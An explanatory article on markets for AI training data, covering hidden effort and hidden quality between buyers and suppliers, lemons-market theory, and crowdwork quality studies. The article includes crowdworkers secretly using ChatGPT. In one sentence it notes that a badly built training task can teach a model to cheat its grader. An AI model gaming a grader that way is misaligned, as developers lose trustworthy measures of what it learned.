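# Data markets for machine learning: asymmetric information between data buyers and data sources

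## What is bought when a firm buys training data, and who knows what?

Training data is what a machine-learning model learns from, such as captioned photographs, sensor readings, questions with good answers, or computer tasks with a way of scoring the attempts. Firms gather much of it themselves or take it from the open web, but they also pay for some. A data market is any arrangement in which a *data buyer*, who wants to train a model or make an estimate, pays a *data source*, which is the person, device or firm that produces the data. An *intermediary*, such as a marketplace, crowdsourcing platform or labelling firm, often stands between them.

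Information is asymmetric when one side of a deal knows something that matters to the other side but that the other side cannot observe. This is common in data markets, where the source knows how carefully it worked or how many gaps its records have, while the buyer receives only a file.

### Forms of trade

The simplest purchase is an existing dataset. Its owner sells a copy or licenses one for training. In China, companies that run apps can now sell records of what their users do. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the rise of AI data companies, people in the trade quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of user behaviour and around 10,000 yuan for a record of a complete computer task.

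Owners can also list datasets on a marketplace such as Amazon Web Services' Data Exchange. The buyer browses a catalogue, reads a description of each dataset's type, origin and freshness, and takes out a subscription or licence.

Crowdsourced labels are small judgements that many people make for a fee, such as whether a picture contains a pedestrian or which of two answers is better. ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on people who train AI for a living, follows a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. She took work from Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers. On one project she scored conversations between a chatbot and its users on whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Many of the users were apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising English.

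Expert-written examples cost far more. Developers pay professionals to write reference answers and explain what makes an answer good, because a financial analysis or an advertisement can't be checked the way software can, by seeing whether the code runs. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for attorneys. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) quotes a recruiting email that the science writer John Horgan received from Mercor in November 2026, offering him work writing prompts and reference answers and grading what models produce.

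The newest product is the graded task environment, a simulated workplace in which a model practises. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, give an imitation of Excel as an example. The model might have to build a table of revenue by region from raw figures, and an automatic grader compares the result with a reference solution. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. The simulated software costs extra, about $20,000 for a plain copy of a website and perhaps $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack.

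### The size of the trade in 2026

Nobody has a firm figure for the size of the whole market. Slator, a publisher that covers the language industry, estimates it at about $9.3 billion for 2026 and $21.5 billion by 2031 in its *Data-for-AI Report*, but calls the estimate indicative. It covers what organisations pay outside suppliers for datasets, managed data services, specialised platforms and licensed data, so it leaves out work by a developer's own staff. A companion article, *An Inside Look at the USD 9 Billion Market That Makes LLMs*, dates the report to March 2026.

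*Feeding the machine*, a feature from December 2025, gives a rough estimate from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion for 2025, counting only AI labs, with most of it from about five companies. The two figures conflict, because if the market is growing, a handful of labs cannot have spent more in 2025 than all buyers together in 2026. Either the definitions differ or at least one estimate is far off.

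Figures for single companies are easier to establish, although press summaries blur them. Mercor is the best-documented case. On July 21, 2026, the technology news outlet The Information reported on a financial document it had obtained. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary published the next day, gives revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, up 70%, with about 91% of it from developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT). *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports a much larger figure, Mercor's own claim of $2 billion in "annual recurring revenue". According to The Information, the $2 billion is June's revenue multiplied by twelve, and Mercor had not taken in that much in any actual year.

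The June figure is roughly consistent with reported contractor pay. It implies revenue of about $167 million for the month, and Mercor passes roughly two-thirds of its revenue, or $111 million, to contractors. According to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story syndicated in the Star, Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $120 million over thirty days. That is about $133 per contractor per day, so $400 an hour is not typical pay.

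For comparison, the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion. Scale AI is an older labelling company that Meta has since mostly absorbed. Adding up such revenues would overstate the size of the trade wherever one intermediary subcontracts to another, because the same money would be counted twice.

Estimates of Chinese spending also conflict. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an exposé of China's data suppliers, puts the core Chinese budget for advanced data at between one and two billion yuan, or at most about $300 million. Yet EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year on American labelling firms alone. The lower figure may exclude foreign suppliers.

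### One purchase, from worker to developer

Before she scored conversations, Katya worked on another Mercor project, which consisted of expert writing. This purchase is a useful example because the feature describes the worker's side in detail. Katya never learned who the customer was, so the developer's side has to come from what other people in the trade told Barber and Denain.

A purchase starts with the developer, which decides what data its model needs. The developer knows where the model fails, what data it already holds and how it plans to use the new data. Suppliers learn only part of this. When Barber and Denain asked the founder of a company that makes training environments how much customers used the product for reinforcement learning and how much for collecting worked examples, the founder thought the question "pretty hard to answer". Some developers build data in-house partly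 to keep their training priorities confidential.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the intermediary Mercor and rivals such as Surge and Outlier as "labor middlemen". Mercor used an AI system to interview Katya about her CV, then required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. The company therefore knew her history and whatever the software recorded. It also knew the client's name and how much the client was paying, neither of which Katya knew.

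Katya and several hundred others then wrote questions that a user might put to a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Only the writer knows for certain whether they worked out an answer themselves or got it from another chatbot. Katya's managers spoke of "the client" and did not say what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation some days later.

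Finished work went to reviewers further down the line, who could judge the text but had not watched anyone write it. A developer at the end of such a chain sees every item and can see after training whether its model has improved, but it does not see the people who did the work. A researcher at a young AI lab raised this worry about contractors with Barber and Denain: "how do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

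Workers and suppliers thus know more about how the data is made, while the developer knows more about how it is used. The developer's advantage matters most for prices, which buyers and intermediaries mostly keep to themselves.

### Why data is an unusual good

Economists call data non-rival because, unlike coal, it is not used up when a buyer uses it. It also costs almost nothing to copy. *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues, 2019) builds its model of a data market on non-rivalry. A source has every reason to sell the same data to each buyer who will pay, and when one buyer pays for better data, the others who receive it benefit too.

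Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale of a task environment costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. At that ratio, a seller who expects more than five customers earns more by refusing exclusivity. Exclusivity does not necessarily cover the know-how behind the data. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that AI labs and ordinary companies draw on the same network of experts, and that what Mercor learns from one group improves its work for the other.

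Buyers also learn the quality of data mainly by training on it. A task can look sensible and teach a model nothing, or teach it to cheat the grader. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, an environment company, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. That is more than most tasks cost to buy, so training on a bad task usually wastes more money than buying it did. According to Huxiu's exposé, large Chinese developers now run ablations, in which they train with and without one supplier's data and compare the results, and they permanently drop suppliers whose data adds nothing. By then the buyer has had the data for some time. Inspecting data before paying is also difficult, partly because a buyer who has seen the data may no longer need to buy it.

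A task's value also depends on the buyer's model, so the same task can be worthless to one developer and valuable to another. If a model fails or passes every attempt, training has no better and worse attempts to compare, and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the model passes about 70% of the time. A supplier who does not know how strong the buyer's model is cannot know what the task is worth to that buyer.

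Theorists usually compress quality into one number, the *noise variance*: the average squared error of a data point around the true value. Take a thermometer in a room at exactly 20 degrees that reads 18 or 22 with equal chance. Each error is 2 degrees, so the noise variance is 4. A better-kept thermometer that errs by 1 degree has a noise variance of 1. In the model of Westenbroek and colleagues, a source's reading is

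*y* = *f*(*x*) + *ε*,

where *f*(*x*) is the true value at the point *x* and *ε* is an error that averages zero. The variance of *ε* falls as the source puts in more effort, with diminishing returns. The buyer knows how effort turns into accuracy but does not know how much effort the source chose.

Noise variance also shows why a data point's value depends on what data the buyer already has. Averaging *n* independent readings divides the noise variance by *n*. If a buyer has one reading from the poorer thermometer, a second cuts the variance from 4 to 2. If a buyer has ten, an eleventh cuts it from 0.40 to about 0.36. The same reading therefore reduces the variance about 55 times as much for the first buyer. Noise variance works well for temperatures and house prices, but poorly for legal memos, which have no single true value to compare them with. The same is true of most of the expert work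 that AI labs now spend so much on.

### Hidden effort, hidden quality and the terms of the theory

*Hidden effort*, which economists call moral hazard, arises when the source chooses how carefully to work after the deal is made and the buyer cannot observe that choice. The standard case is a labeller who clicks at random. Suppose a labeller is paid 10 cents for each answer to a yes-or-no question. Careful work costs the labeller 6 cents' worth of time and gives the right answer 90% of the time, while random clicking costs 1 cent and is right half the time. The careful labeller therefore gains 4 cents a label and the random clicker gains 9. Something similar can happen along a chain of firms. Huxiu's exposé describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through layers of subcontractors until the rate was 1.5 to 3 yuan an item, with careful labels on the first 5% of the items and padding for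 the other 95%.

*Hidden quality*, or adverse selection, arises when the source knows something about the data before the deal that the buyer does not. Suppose a hospital is selling patient records it knows are patchy. A bonus for diligence will not help, because the records already exist. If a buyer would pay $100,000 for complete records and $40,000 for patchy ones, but cannot tell them apart and thinks both equally likely, it will offer at most $70,000. A hospital with complete records that needs $80,000 to cover its legal and preparation costs will then refuse to sell, leaving the hospital with patchy records in the market.

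Two conditions recur in nearly every proposed remedy. The *participation constraint* requires that a source expect to be paid at least what the work costs it. The flat 10 cents meets this condition, since careful work costs only 6. *Incentive compatibility* requires that the source do best for itself by making the intended effort or reporting honestly. The flat 10 cents fails this condition. If the buyer instead pays 15 cents for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one, careful work earns 13.5 cents on average, or 7.5 after costs, while random clicking earns 7.5, or 6.5 after costs. Both conditions then hold, provided the buyer can tell which answers are right.

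Under that contract, careful work is better for a labeller than random clicking, whatever other labellers do. A choice that is best regardless of what everyone else chooses is a *dominant strategy*. Often no such choice exists. Suppose the buyer does not know the right answers and pays two labellers whenever they agree. Each labeller's best choice now depends on the other's. The usual tool for such cases is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. If the payment is large enough, it is a Nash equilibrium for both labellers to work carefully. It is also a Nash equilibrium for both to answer "yes" to every question, since they then always agree, and a labeller who switched to careful work alone would put in more effort and be paid less.

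## Why can a buyer not simply inspect data before paying?

Once a buyer has seen a whole dataset, it can keep a copy and has little reason to pay. Sellers therefore show little in advance, and buyers have to decide mostly without inspecting the data. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 that sellers of any kind of information face this problem. In 1970, George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not.

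### Arrow's information paradox

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a "fundamental paradox" in selling information such as an invention: the buyer does not know what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free. Suppose a chemist discovers that a cheap alloy withstands extreme heat, and asks a furnace maker for $1 million to say which alloy it is. The furnace maker cannot tell whether the answer is worth $1 million without hearing it, but after hearing it, he can order the alloy without paying the chemist.

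Arrow also offered a solution, which is to give the chemist a legal right over the use of the discovery, such as a patent. The chemist can then tell everyone about it and still charge for its use. But Arrow thought such rights could only ever be partial, because using information tends to reveal it, employees take it with them when they change jobs, and it is hard to say where one piece of information ends and a similar one begins. Where rights fall short, he suggested that a buyer might rely on the average past value of that kind of information.

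Both the way out and the fallback appear in today's data deals. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) catalogues deals made between 2020 and 2025. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year for posts it could already read on the website. Google needed permission and convenient access, so the paradox barely applies to that deal. The publisher HarperCollins licenses books for a flat $5,000 a title, which resembles Arrow's fallback of paying the average.

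A licence protects the seller less when the data has never been public. Training happens inside the buyer's company, so a seller who hands over its files for evaluation may never find out whether the buyer trained on them.

### What a buyer can learn without taking the data

Unlike the chemist's secret, which is a single fact, a dataset usually gets its value from many records together, so a seller can give away 500 records out of a million and still have nearly everything left to sell. The seller can also publish a summary of how many records there are, where they come from and how old they are.

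Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that inspecting data, unlike inspecting a physical good, gives the buyer a perfect copy. Sellers are therefore cautious about what they show, and the free preview on a real marketplace is often a single sample, according to *Data Valuation and Selection in a Federated Model Marketplace* (2025). A larger preview costs the seller more, because the buyer keeps it and will pay only for the rest.

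Samples also miss rare cases. Suppose a buyer wants scans of a disease that appears in one scan in 10,000. A random sample of 500 scans from a suitable archive will contain no such case about 95% of the time, so it looks much like a sample from an archive that has none. *Neither Consent nor Property* (Zhang and Zhu, 2025) reports this problem in the Chinese data trade, based on fieldwork between 2022 and 2025 that included more than 30 interviews. Buyers of medical data asked for extracts before signing, but the extracts did not reveal how well an archive covered rare conditions or whether its accompanying information was reliable throughout.

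Some of what a buyer needs to know is not in the data. Reading a file does not establish whether the seller holds the copyright or whether the people described in it gave valid consent. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that these questions can remain unanswered even after an investigation.

The most direct test would be to train the buyer's model on the seller's data and measure the improvement on the buyer's test questions. But as *SecDVA* (2026) describes the problem, the seller's dataset and the buyer's test set both stay private until the purchase, so the two sides would have to calculate the dataset's value without showing each other their data.

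### Akerlof's market for lemons

If the data stays hidden, buyers will pay only for average quality, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that sellers of high-value information then leave because the price is too low. The general argument comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). The hospitals in the previous section were a case with two grades of data, in which patchy records drove complete ones out of the market. With many grades, the whole market can disappear.

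Suppose the quality *q* of datasets is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A dataset is worth *q* to its owner and 1.5*q* to a buyer, so every sale would create value. Owners know the quality of their own data. Buyers know only the overall spread. At a price *p* between 0 and 1:

- only owners with *q* below *p* will sell;
- the average quality on offer is therefore *p*/2;
- the average value to a buyer is 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*.

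At any price up to 1, the buyer loses a quarter of the price on average. Paying more than 1 does not help, because every owner then sells, but the average dataset is still worth only 0.75 to the buyer.

Suppose a dataset of quality 1 is worth $100,000 to its owner. An offer of $60,000 attracts datasets worth an average of $30,000 to their owners and $45,000 to the buyer. If the buyer cuts the offer to $45,000, the owners of the best remaining data withdraw, and the average value to the buyer falls to $33,750. Each further cut has the same effect, and the buyer avoids a loss only at a price of zero. No trade takes place, although each sale would have created $25,000 of value on average.

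This result depends on how much more the data is worth to buyers than to owners. If it were worth more than twice as much, its average value to buyers would exceed the price, and every dataset could sell. Such a gap may be common for training data, since many owners have no model of their own to train.

The collapse also requires buyers to realize that accepted offers lose money on average, and in laboratory experiments most people do not. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes an experiment with the same structure. Participants bid for a company whose shares were worth anything from $0 to $100 to its current owners and 50% more to the bidder. Only the owners would know the true value when they decided whether to accept. More than 90% of participants made a positive offer, most of them between $50 and $75. An offer of $60 is accepted 60% of the time, and when it is, the bidder loses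 $15 on average. When 69 business students played 20 rounds for money, with feedback after each, only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

In *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, Charness and Levin (2009) replaced the owner with face-down cards, so participants had no other person to misjudge. Many still bid too much, which suggests that people find it hard to work out in advance what they would learn if their bid were accepted. Inexperienced data buyers might therefore keep a lemons market going for some time at their own expense. Commercial experience does not necessarily help. In a related auction experiment that Thaler describes, construction managers did no better than students.

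### When the seller does not know either

The bidders usually reasoned that the company was worth $50 on average to its owners and $75 to themselves, so a price in between would suit both sides. That reasoning would have been right if the owners had known no more than the bidders did.

Similarly, a dataset owner who cannot judge the quality of its data expects it to be worth 0.5, and the buyer expects 0.75. Both sides expect to gain at any price between the two, so every dataset sells. At a price of 0.6, the owner gains 0.1 on average and the buyer 0.15. The buyer still loses money whenever *q* is below 0.4, which happens in 40% of purchases, but the good datasets more than make up for these losses because their owners have not withdrawn them. One bad purchase is therefore weak evidence that a seller was hiding something.

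Akerlof noted that his market recovers when both sides have the same estimates of quality. Kartik and Zhong (2023), in *Lemonade from Lemons*, study a seller who names a price and a buyer who accepts or refuses. On average, each side does equally well whether both know the value precisely or neither knows anything about it. Trade fails in these models because one side knows more than the other. But when neither side knows the value, a buyer can still end up with data it has little use for.

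Often neither the buyer nor the seller knows what training data is worth, because its value depends on the buyer's model and existing data. *Selling Data To a Machine Learner* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2022) assumes that neither side knows the quality at the start, since the seller cannot see the buyer's model and the buyer cannot see the data. *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) shows that two buyers with equally accurate models can value the same dataset differently. Zhang and Zhu found in their fieldwork that sellers frequently did not know what their data would be worth to a particular buyer, and they therefore describe the difficulty as often "not a textbook lemons market".

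However, a seller may not know how useful its data is but can still know how carefully it was made. The subcontractors in the previous section who padded 95% of an order knew what they had done. Suppose the buyer's value is 1.5*qf*, where *q* is the condition of the data, which only the seller knows, and *f* is its fit with the buyer's model, which nobody knows. If *f* averages 1 and is independent of *q*, the buyer's average value at price *p* is still 0.75*p*, so the market collapses exactly as before, even though both sides are equally ignorant about fit. A publisher licensing its back catalogue probably knows little more than the buyer about the data's value, whereas a labelling firm delivering a fresh batch is closer to Akerlof's seller, who knows the quality when the buyer does not.

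### What decides whether a data market collapses, shrinks or works

Many sellers know only roughly how good their data is. Suppose each owner knows only whether its dataset is among the worst fifth. An owner whose dataset is not in that group expects a quality of 0.6 and will accept any price above that. An average dataset is worth 0.75 to the buyer, so a price of 0.7 keeps every owner in the market. If owners instead know only whether their data is among the best fifth, those with the best data want at least 0.9 and withdraw. The remaining datasets have an average quality of 0.4 and are worth an average of 0.6 to the buyer, so their owners can still sell at a price between 0.4 and 0.6.

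Even in the favourable case, buyers' expectations can prevent most of the gains from trade. Suppose the seller names the price, and buyers suspect that anyone willing to sell has data from the worst fifth, whatever price they ask. Buyers will then pay at most 0.15, the average value of such data to them. Owners of better data refuse to sell at that price, which confirms the suspicion. Trade produces only 4% of its potential value.

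Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, study how bad such outcomes can get when the two sides also differ privately in how much they care about quality. Under fairly broad conditions, an informed seller and an uninformed buyer always achieve at least

π² / 4*e*

of the possible gains from trade, where π is the probability that the seller has received the worst news it could receive, and *e* is about 2.718. The guarantee is small. It comes to 2.3% if π is one half and 0.09% if π is one tenth, so it rules out total collapse but is too weak to predict how well a market will do. In one of their examples, with two grades of quality that the seller can tell apart, one equilibrium achieves two-thirds of the possible gains and the worst achieves an eighth. Akerlof's collapse does not contradict the guarantee, because when owners know quality exactly, the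 very worst quality has a probability of practically zero.

**Partial inspection.** A check that reliably rejects the worst data can rescue a market, even if it doesn't measure quality precisely. If owners again know *q* exactly and a free check removes every dataset with quality below *a*, the average quality on offer at price *p* is (*a* + *p*)/2, which is worth 0.75(*a* + *p*) to the buyer. The buyer breaks even or better as long as *p* is at most 3*a*. If competition between buyers pushes the price up to that limit, the results are as follows.

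| The check rejects | Price | Share of all datasets sold | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| the worst 10% | 0.30 | 20% | 8% |
| the worst 20% | 0.60 | 40% | 32% |
| the worst third | 1.00 | 67% | 89% |

Crude tests for duplicates or corrupted files may therefore be worth more than they seem, even though they can't show what a model will learn from the data. Real checks cost money and are sometimes wrong, which would lower these figures.

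Akerlof observed that brand names let customers retaliate against poor quality by no longer buying. Data buyers can do the same once training has shown them what they bought. Suppose an honest batch earns a supplier $40,000 and a padded one earns $100,000, after which the buyer leaves for good. If a satisfied buyer places another order with probability *r* each time, honest work earns $40,000/(1 − *r*) in total, which exceeds $100,000 when *r* is above 0.6. A supplier selling a single archive expects no further orders, so the buyer cannot threaten to withhold them, but the buyer can still start small. Zhang and Zhu found that buyers commonly bought a pilot dataset first and expanded if it proved useful.

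Learning by buying can be slow, however. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (Hossain and Chen, 2023) models buyers who learn what data is worth to them through repeated purchases at fixed prices. Because datasets may be worth more or less together than separately, a buyer facing ten sellers has 1,023 possible bundles to consider.

Unlike someone who sells a car, the owner of a dataset keeps the original, so the cost of selling may have little to do with quality. If that cost is 0.1 for every owner, any price between 0.1 and 0.75 keeps all the data, good and bad, on the market. The lemons problem returns when good data costs more to sell than bad data, for instance because the sale is exclusive or the buyer might leak copies and spoil later sales. Even without that problem, a single price for good and bad data gives owners no reason to improve theirs because, as Akerlof put it,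 the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers.

Data sales can be scarce for reasons other than a lemons problem. Zhang and Zhu report that one of them, while working at a research institute affiliated with the Shanghai Data Exchange in late 2023, found few completed sales of sensitive data such as clinical and financial records. A central reason was fear of punishment. Chinese law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of annual turnover for serious privacy violations, and responsible individuals can be personally liable. At a medical-imaging start-up that the same researcher advised, the main obstacle was winning the trust of the hospital department heads who controlled the scans, and a better way to inspect the scans would not have removed that obstacle.

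## How good is the data that buyers actually receive?

The data that buyers receive ranges from nearly perfect to little better than guesses. The best measurements of quality come from advertising and academic research, where someone could check the data against the right answers. Evidence about the firms that supply AI laboratories comes mainly from journalists and leaked documents, which can show that workers submitted bad data but not how much.

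Bad data has at least four causes: a worker may be careless, lack the skill, have misunderstood unclear instructions, or be cheating, for example by claiming a false identity. The file can look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A bonus might make a careless worker careful, but it will not help someone who can't understand the speaker in a recording. Only a few studies can separate these causes, usually because the researchers randomly varied one condition or questioned the workers.

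### Profiles sold by data brokers

Data brokers infer people's characteristics from the websites they visit and sell advertisers lists of, say, men or travel enthusiasts. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, checked more than 90 such lists from 19 brokers. In late 2016, the researchers compared the brokers' profiles of people in an online survey panel with the age, gender and interests those people had stated. The hit rate in the table is the share of people on a list who belonged on it.

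| List | Brokers tested | Average hit rate | Share of population | Hit rate ÷ population share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 14 | 42.3% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Aged 18–24 | 6 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Aged 25–34 | 9 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.4 |
| Aged 35–44 | 10 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Interested in sports | 14 | 87.4% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Interested in fitness | 8 | 82.1% | 48% | 1.7 |
| Interested in travel | 16 | 72.8% | 56% | 1.3 |

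The last column is more informative than the hit rate. The sports lists were 87% accurate, but about two-thirds of people would have qualified anyway, because anyone who played or followed any sport counted.

The lists of men appear to be worse than a random selection. This comparison may be unfair to the brokers, because the benchmark is the share of men in the population, not in the panel. If women made up 60% of the panel, a random list would be 40% men, and the brokers would have done slightly better than chance. The differences between brokers are harder to explain this way. The best broker's list was 62.7% men and the worst broker's was 25.7%, and an advertiser had no easy way to tell which was better.

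Some of the error probably arose because families share computers. The hit rate for men was 51.4% in households without children and 37.2% in households with them. A broker that sees only browsing records can do little to correct this.

Whether such mediocre data is worth buying depends on its use. In a separate test in early 2016, Neumann and colleagues asked six advertising platforms to show a charity's advertisements to Australian men aged 25 to 54. The platforms chose both the brokers' data and the websites. On average, 59% of the advertisements reached the intended men, with platforms ranging from 40% to 72%, compared with about 26.5% of untargeted advertisements. But targeting raised the cost of showing a thousand banner advertisements from $1.67 to $4.20, so a thousand views by the intended men cost about $7.10 with targeting and $6.30 without it. By the same calculation, targeting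 lowered the cost of a thousand such views from $45 to $32 for video advertisements, which are much more expensive to place.

These averages come from one country's campaign and from a method of tracking people that is now a decade old. But a developer who buys training data faces a similar calculation, because it also has to pay for the computing the data will use.

### When higher pay buys better work

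Paying workers more may not get a buyer more careful work. In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the effect of higher pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for small fees. Better-paid workers did more tasks but did not do them any better. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher fee gave them no extra motivation.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that the quality of the data depends on the task and on what workers believe they must do to get paid. They asked 1,000 MTurk workers to proofread an article into which they had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone earned a base payment of 50 cents. One group could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found, a second group received the extra dollar regardless, and a third received no bonus.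 Workers in both bonus groups found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than those without a bonus. The conditional bonus was cheaper, with average total pay of $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50.

Ho and colleagues think an unconditional dollar improved the work because pay on MTurk always depends on quality to some extent. A buyer can reject bad work, which also damages the worker's record, so workers take more care when more money is at stake. To test this, the researchers told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their basic pay. Among workers without a bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes. Because the researchers assigned the guarantee at random, this is good evidence of hidden effort, with similar workers doing less on the same task when they had less to lose. The risk of rejection may also explain Mason and Watts's result, since their additional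 instructions may have shown workers how much work was enough.

The size of the bonus matters up to a point. In a further experiment, a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect on proofreading, but across all the amounts tested, workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar. Yin and colleagues (2013) found in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* that the size of a bonus alone changed neither effort nor quality. But according to Ho and colleagues, the smallest bonus in that study was already four times the basic pay, so it may have been enough to get workers' best effort. When Yin and colleagues changed the bonus between two tasks of the same kind, the quality of work on the second task rose or fell with it.

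The wording of the target mattered at least as much as the money. Ho and colleagues offered some workers a bonus for finding five mistakes in a text and others the same bonus for finding 25% of what other workers found. The text contained 20 mistakes, so the 25% target required five at most. Yet workers with that target found 1.9 more mistakes on average, perhaps because they did not know the total and aimed high to be safe. A buyer who saw only the results might have concluded that the workers with the fixed target were lazier or less able.

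To separate effort from skill, Ho and colleagues compared four tasks:

- **Proofreading.** Workers who spent longer found more mistakes, about 0.42 more per additional minute, and bonuses helped.
- **Spotting differences between pictures.** Slower workers again did better. A conditional bonus improved the results even compared with a flat payment of the same maximum amount.
- **Copying out handwriting.** Time made no clear difference, and neither did a bonus. Workers already got 95.2% of the words right without one, so they had little room to improve.
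- **Transcribing speakers with heavy accents.** Workers got only 75.4% of the words right, so there was plenty of room to improve, but three different bonuses all failed to help. Most of these workers were probably already doing as well as they could.

The comparison covers only four tasks, and time is a rough measure of effort. Still, it suggests an inexpensive test, in which a buyer orders a small batch at a flat rate and checks whether the slower workers do better. If they don't, finding other workers is likely to help more than offering the current ones a bonus. The test requires a way to score the work, which is easy for inserted spelling mistakes and much harder for a legal memo.

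### Careless people and impostors

A buyer may also receive work from people who misrepresent who they are. Most of the evidence comes from online surveys, but many of the platforms used for those surveys also supply training data.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* recounts a dispute about where nonsensical answers come from. In 2022, Webb and Tangney concluded that fewer than 3% of the responses in their MTurk sample came from humans, and blamed bots (automated programs) for the rest. The researcher Justin Sulik objected that they had included unfinished questionnaires and attributed every failed attention check, a question designed to catch people who are not reading, to a bot. Real people often fail these checks, and Webb and Tangney's survey was also long, boring and badly paid. Sulik expects 5% to 10% of online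 responses to be junk, depending on the platform.

Jaffe and colleagues (2026) investigated who was giving the bad answers. They showed MTurk workers with a record of poor responses pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. Of these workers, 96% used the Indian names, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. The researchers then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews, where real people appeared, many of whom spoke little English. They also found online groups that traded advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering MTurk worker accounts for sale.

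An attention check could not have shown this, because people who do not understand a question may give the same answer as people who do not read it. The pictures and interviews revealed who the respondents were, which could separate fraud from ordinary carelessness. They are less useful for separating fraud from low skill, because someone who buys an account to reach a survey meant for Americans may try hard and still not understand the questions.

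Leib Litman, one of the researchers, co-founded CloudResearch, a company that sells access to screened survey participants. He has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the problem is people whom a good platform can screen out. The interviews are still strong evidence, because a bot could not have appeared on camera between 2018 and 2023, when the team did this work.

Data quality differs a great deal between platforms. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) bought answers from 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. Firms that recruit and manage their own panel supplied the best human answers, and marketplaces that pool respondents from many suppliers supplied the worst. The best panels charged more but cost the least per answer of acceptable quality. For example, if 90% of answers at $2 are usable, each usable one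 costs $2.22, compared with $2.50 if only 40% of answers at $1 are usable.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific, which runs its own panel, paid for the study and that two Prolific employees co-wrote it. The study's ranking of platforms therefore favours the kind of company that funded it.

### Work that language models do for the workers

Language models gave workers a much easier way to save effort. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 MTurk workers a dollar for each medical abstract they summarised (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The researchers trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts, then applied it to the workers' 46 summaries. It classified 15 to 21 of them (33% to 46%) as machine-written, depending on the confidence threshold.

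In July, a larger study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific had used a model for the same kind of task. The researchers then randomly assigned another 720 workers to different conditions. An estimated 27.6% used a model when there were no precautions, compared with about 16% when the researchers directly asked workers not to and also made copying difficult, either by showing the abstract as an image or by disabling copy and paste. Workers' own reports were unreliable. Of the 31 who had almost certainly used a model, judging by impossibly fast completion times or pasted traces of ChatGPT's website, only 11 admitted it.

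The machine-written summaries were better by an ordinary measure of quality, keeping 40% of the important keywords compared with 31% for the human ones, but they also resembled one another much more closely. Suppose a buyer averages many workers' estimates of a quantity. Each human estimate has a noise variance of 4, and a model's estimate has a variance of 1, but every worker who consults the model submits the same number.

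| Workers | Who use the model | Noise variance of the average | If nobody used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.118 | 0.040 |

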